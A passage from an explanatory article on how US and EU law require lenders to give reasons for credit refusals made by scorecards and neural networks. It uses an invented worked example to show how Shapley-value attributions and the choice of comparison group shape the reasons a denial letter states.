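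The official commentary on Regulation B was written with scorecards in mind. It suggests that listing more than four reasons in a denial letter is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a main one. But the letter doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can say "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

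The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the rule for many lenders, addressed black boxes in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), says that complex algorithms don't excuse a lender from giving reasons. If a model is so complex that the lender can't identify the reason for a refusal, using it may be illegal, as Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explains. The second, CFPB (2023), says that when the Bureau's sample form doesn't list the real reason, lenders must still give it rather than tick another, even if it would surprise or anger the applicant. "There is no special exemption for artificial intelligence," the Bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, said in HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders' use of A.I*.

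The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed its interpretation but not the duty itself, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, an article in the trade magazine National Mortgage Professional, reports that the Bureau took much the same position again in a new circular in May 2026. Even if that report is mistaken, lenders can't safely assume the withdrawals allow them to give vague reasons, because applicants can sue under the Act.

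### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors worry instead that a model's bad predictions could lose the bank money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued guidance on this "model risk", and it shaped how American banks checked their models for the next fifteen years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced it on 17 April. The regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

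In the new guidance, regulators ask for "effective challenge", meaning that independent experts with the standing to force changes should criticise a model throughout its life. These experts should examine its design, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. A neural network can pass this review. Where evaluating the theory behind a model isn't practical, the regulators suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. If a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank should still learn how the model was designed and test how well it performs.

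The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary neural networks that predict defaults, but not generative AI or AI agents. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The bank doesn't have to show applicants the results of this process.

### One refused loan under both systems

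Suppose that a bank approves loans for people who score at least 200 points, and that an applicant scores 150 on this scorecard (all the numbers are invented):

| Characteristic | Applicant | Points | Average points of people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limits in use | 85% | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Age of oldest account | 2 years | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| Income | 30,000 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
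| Late payments in the past year | None | 60 | 52 | None |

The commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to choose the reasons by this comparison with people who just passed, so an American bank would list credit use, the age of the oldest account, and income. It also allows a comparison with all applicants, which might put the reasons in a different order. Either way, a clerk can work out the reasons by subtraction. For a model that only adds up points, the shortfalls equal the Shapley values for the same comparison group, so attribution by Shapley values would produce the same list.

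The applicant can also learn what would have got the loan approved. If the scorecard gives 70 points to people who use 25% of their credit limits, paying debt down to that level would raise the applicant's total from 150 to 200, and the bank would approve the loan.

Now suppose that the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural network that gives the applicant the same score. With the same income and no late payments, the network's scores are:

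| Oldest account | 85% of limits in use | 25% of limits in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 150 | 160 |
| 10 years | 190 | 210 |

The bank compares the applicant with someone who has a ten-year-old account, uses 25% of their limits and scores 210. The Shapley values divide the 60-point gap into 45 points for the age of the account and 15 for credit use. A letter that lists these two reasons, in that order, would probably satisfy Regulation B. But an applicant who responds by paying off debt will score only 160, and the bank will refuse the loan again. The applicant can't tell from the letter that lower credit use would help much more if the account were older.

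The choice of comparison can also remove a reason from the letter. Suppose the bank's typical applicant also has a two-year-old account but uses only 25% of their credit limits. Compared with that person, credit use explains the whole 10-point gap and account age explains none of it. The bank could then leave out account age, even though it did the most to keep the applicant below 200. A scorecard has the same weakness, but anyone who reads it can see how many points an older account would have added.

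Four reasons also explain less when a model has many inputs. If a network spreads a 60-point shortfall over 300 inputs and the largest four account for 3 points each, a letter naming those four would be accurate but explain only 12 of the 60 points. If some inputs are numbers from an embedding, the bank may not be able to name them. A refusal based mainly on such inputs falls under the warning in the CFPB's 2022 circular that using the model might be illegal.

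If the same person applied in Vienna and a computer alone made the decision, they could ask for an explanation under the GDPR. If the bank used the scorecard, it could send a short table of ranges and points. If it used the network, it could explain that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's account had been ten years old and they had used 25% of their limits, but that neither change alone would have been enough. This would help the applicant more than the American letter, because it shows that paying off debt won't be enough for now.

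But the bank chooses which changes to mention, and it could leave out that the applicant's postcode also affected the result. A court might find that this explanation fails to describe the procedure the bank "actually applied", but the applicant would first need some reason to suspect the omission.

### Whether the reasons are any use

Consumer groups defend these duties because people can't challenge a decision they don't understand. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that reasons let people find mistakes, recognise discrimination and decide whether to complain. It adds that companies are less likely to use unfair criteria if they know they may have to disclose them. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* offers some support, since the customer discovered that something was wrong from the company's account of her excellent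 credit, which contradicted the refusal.

Her case also shows that a right can be of little use in practice. When the CJEU ruled in 2025, she was still trying to get her explanation more than five years after an Austrian court first found in her favour, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long.

Critics can also point out that the lender writes the reasons and the applicant can't compare them with the model. A lender therefore has much more incentive to make the letter look acceptable than to make it faithful to the model. This worry seems realistic, since the CFPB wrote its second circular partly because it thought some lenders were relying on checklists. Even BEUC warns that Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation" unless the EU issues clear guidelines. BEUC wants people to be able to base complaints to national authorities on the explanations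 they receive, but several EU countries had yet to appoint those authorities when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timetable. AlgoSoc published an essay doubting that the article will add much in any case, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

Reasons are probably most useful for correcting wrong facts, which an applicant can do even if the bank's attribution ranked the reasons badly. They are much less useful for finding discrimination, because that requires comparing many applicants.

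Such comparisons recently began to carry less legal weight in the United States. Under the "effects test" in Regulation B, a lender could break the rules with a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group much more than others, unless it had a good enough business reason. CFPB (2026) removed the test after concluding that the Act doesn't authorise it. The change took effect on 21 July, and the summary in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* mentions no change to the duty to give reasons. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that two organisations sued in October to overturn the amendments. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, but intent is hard to prove when a network learned the pattern from data and nobody at the bank chose it.
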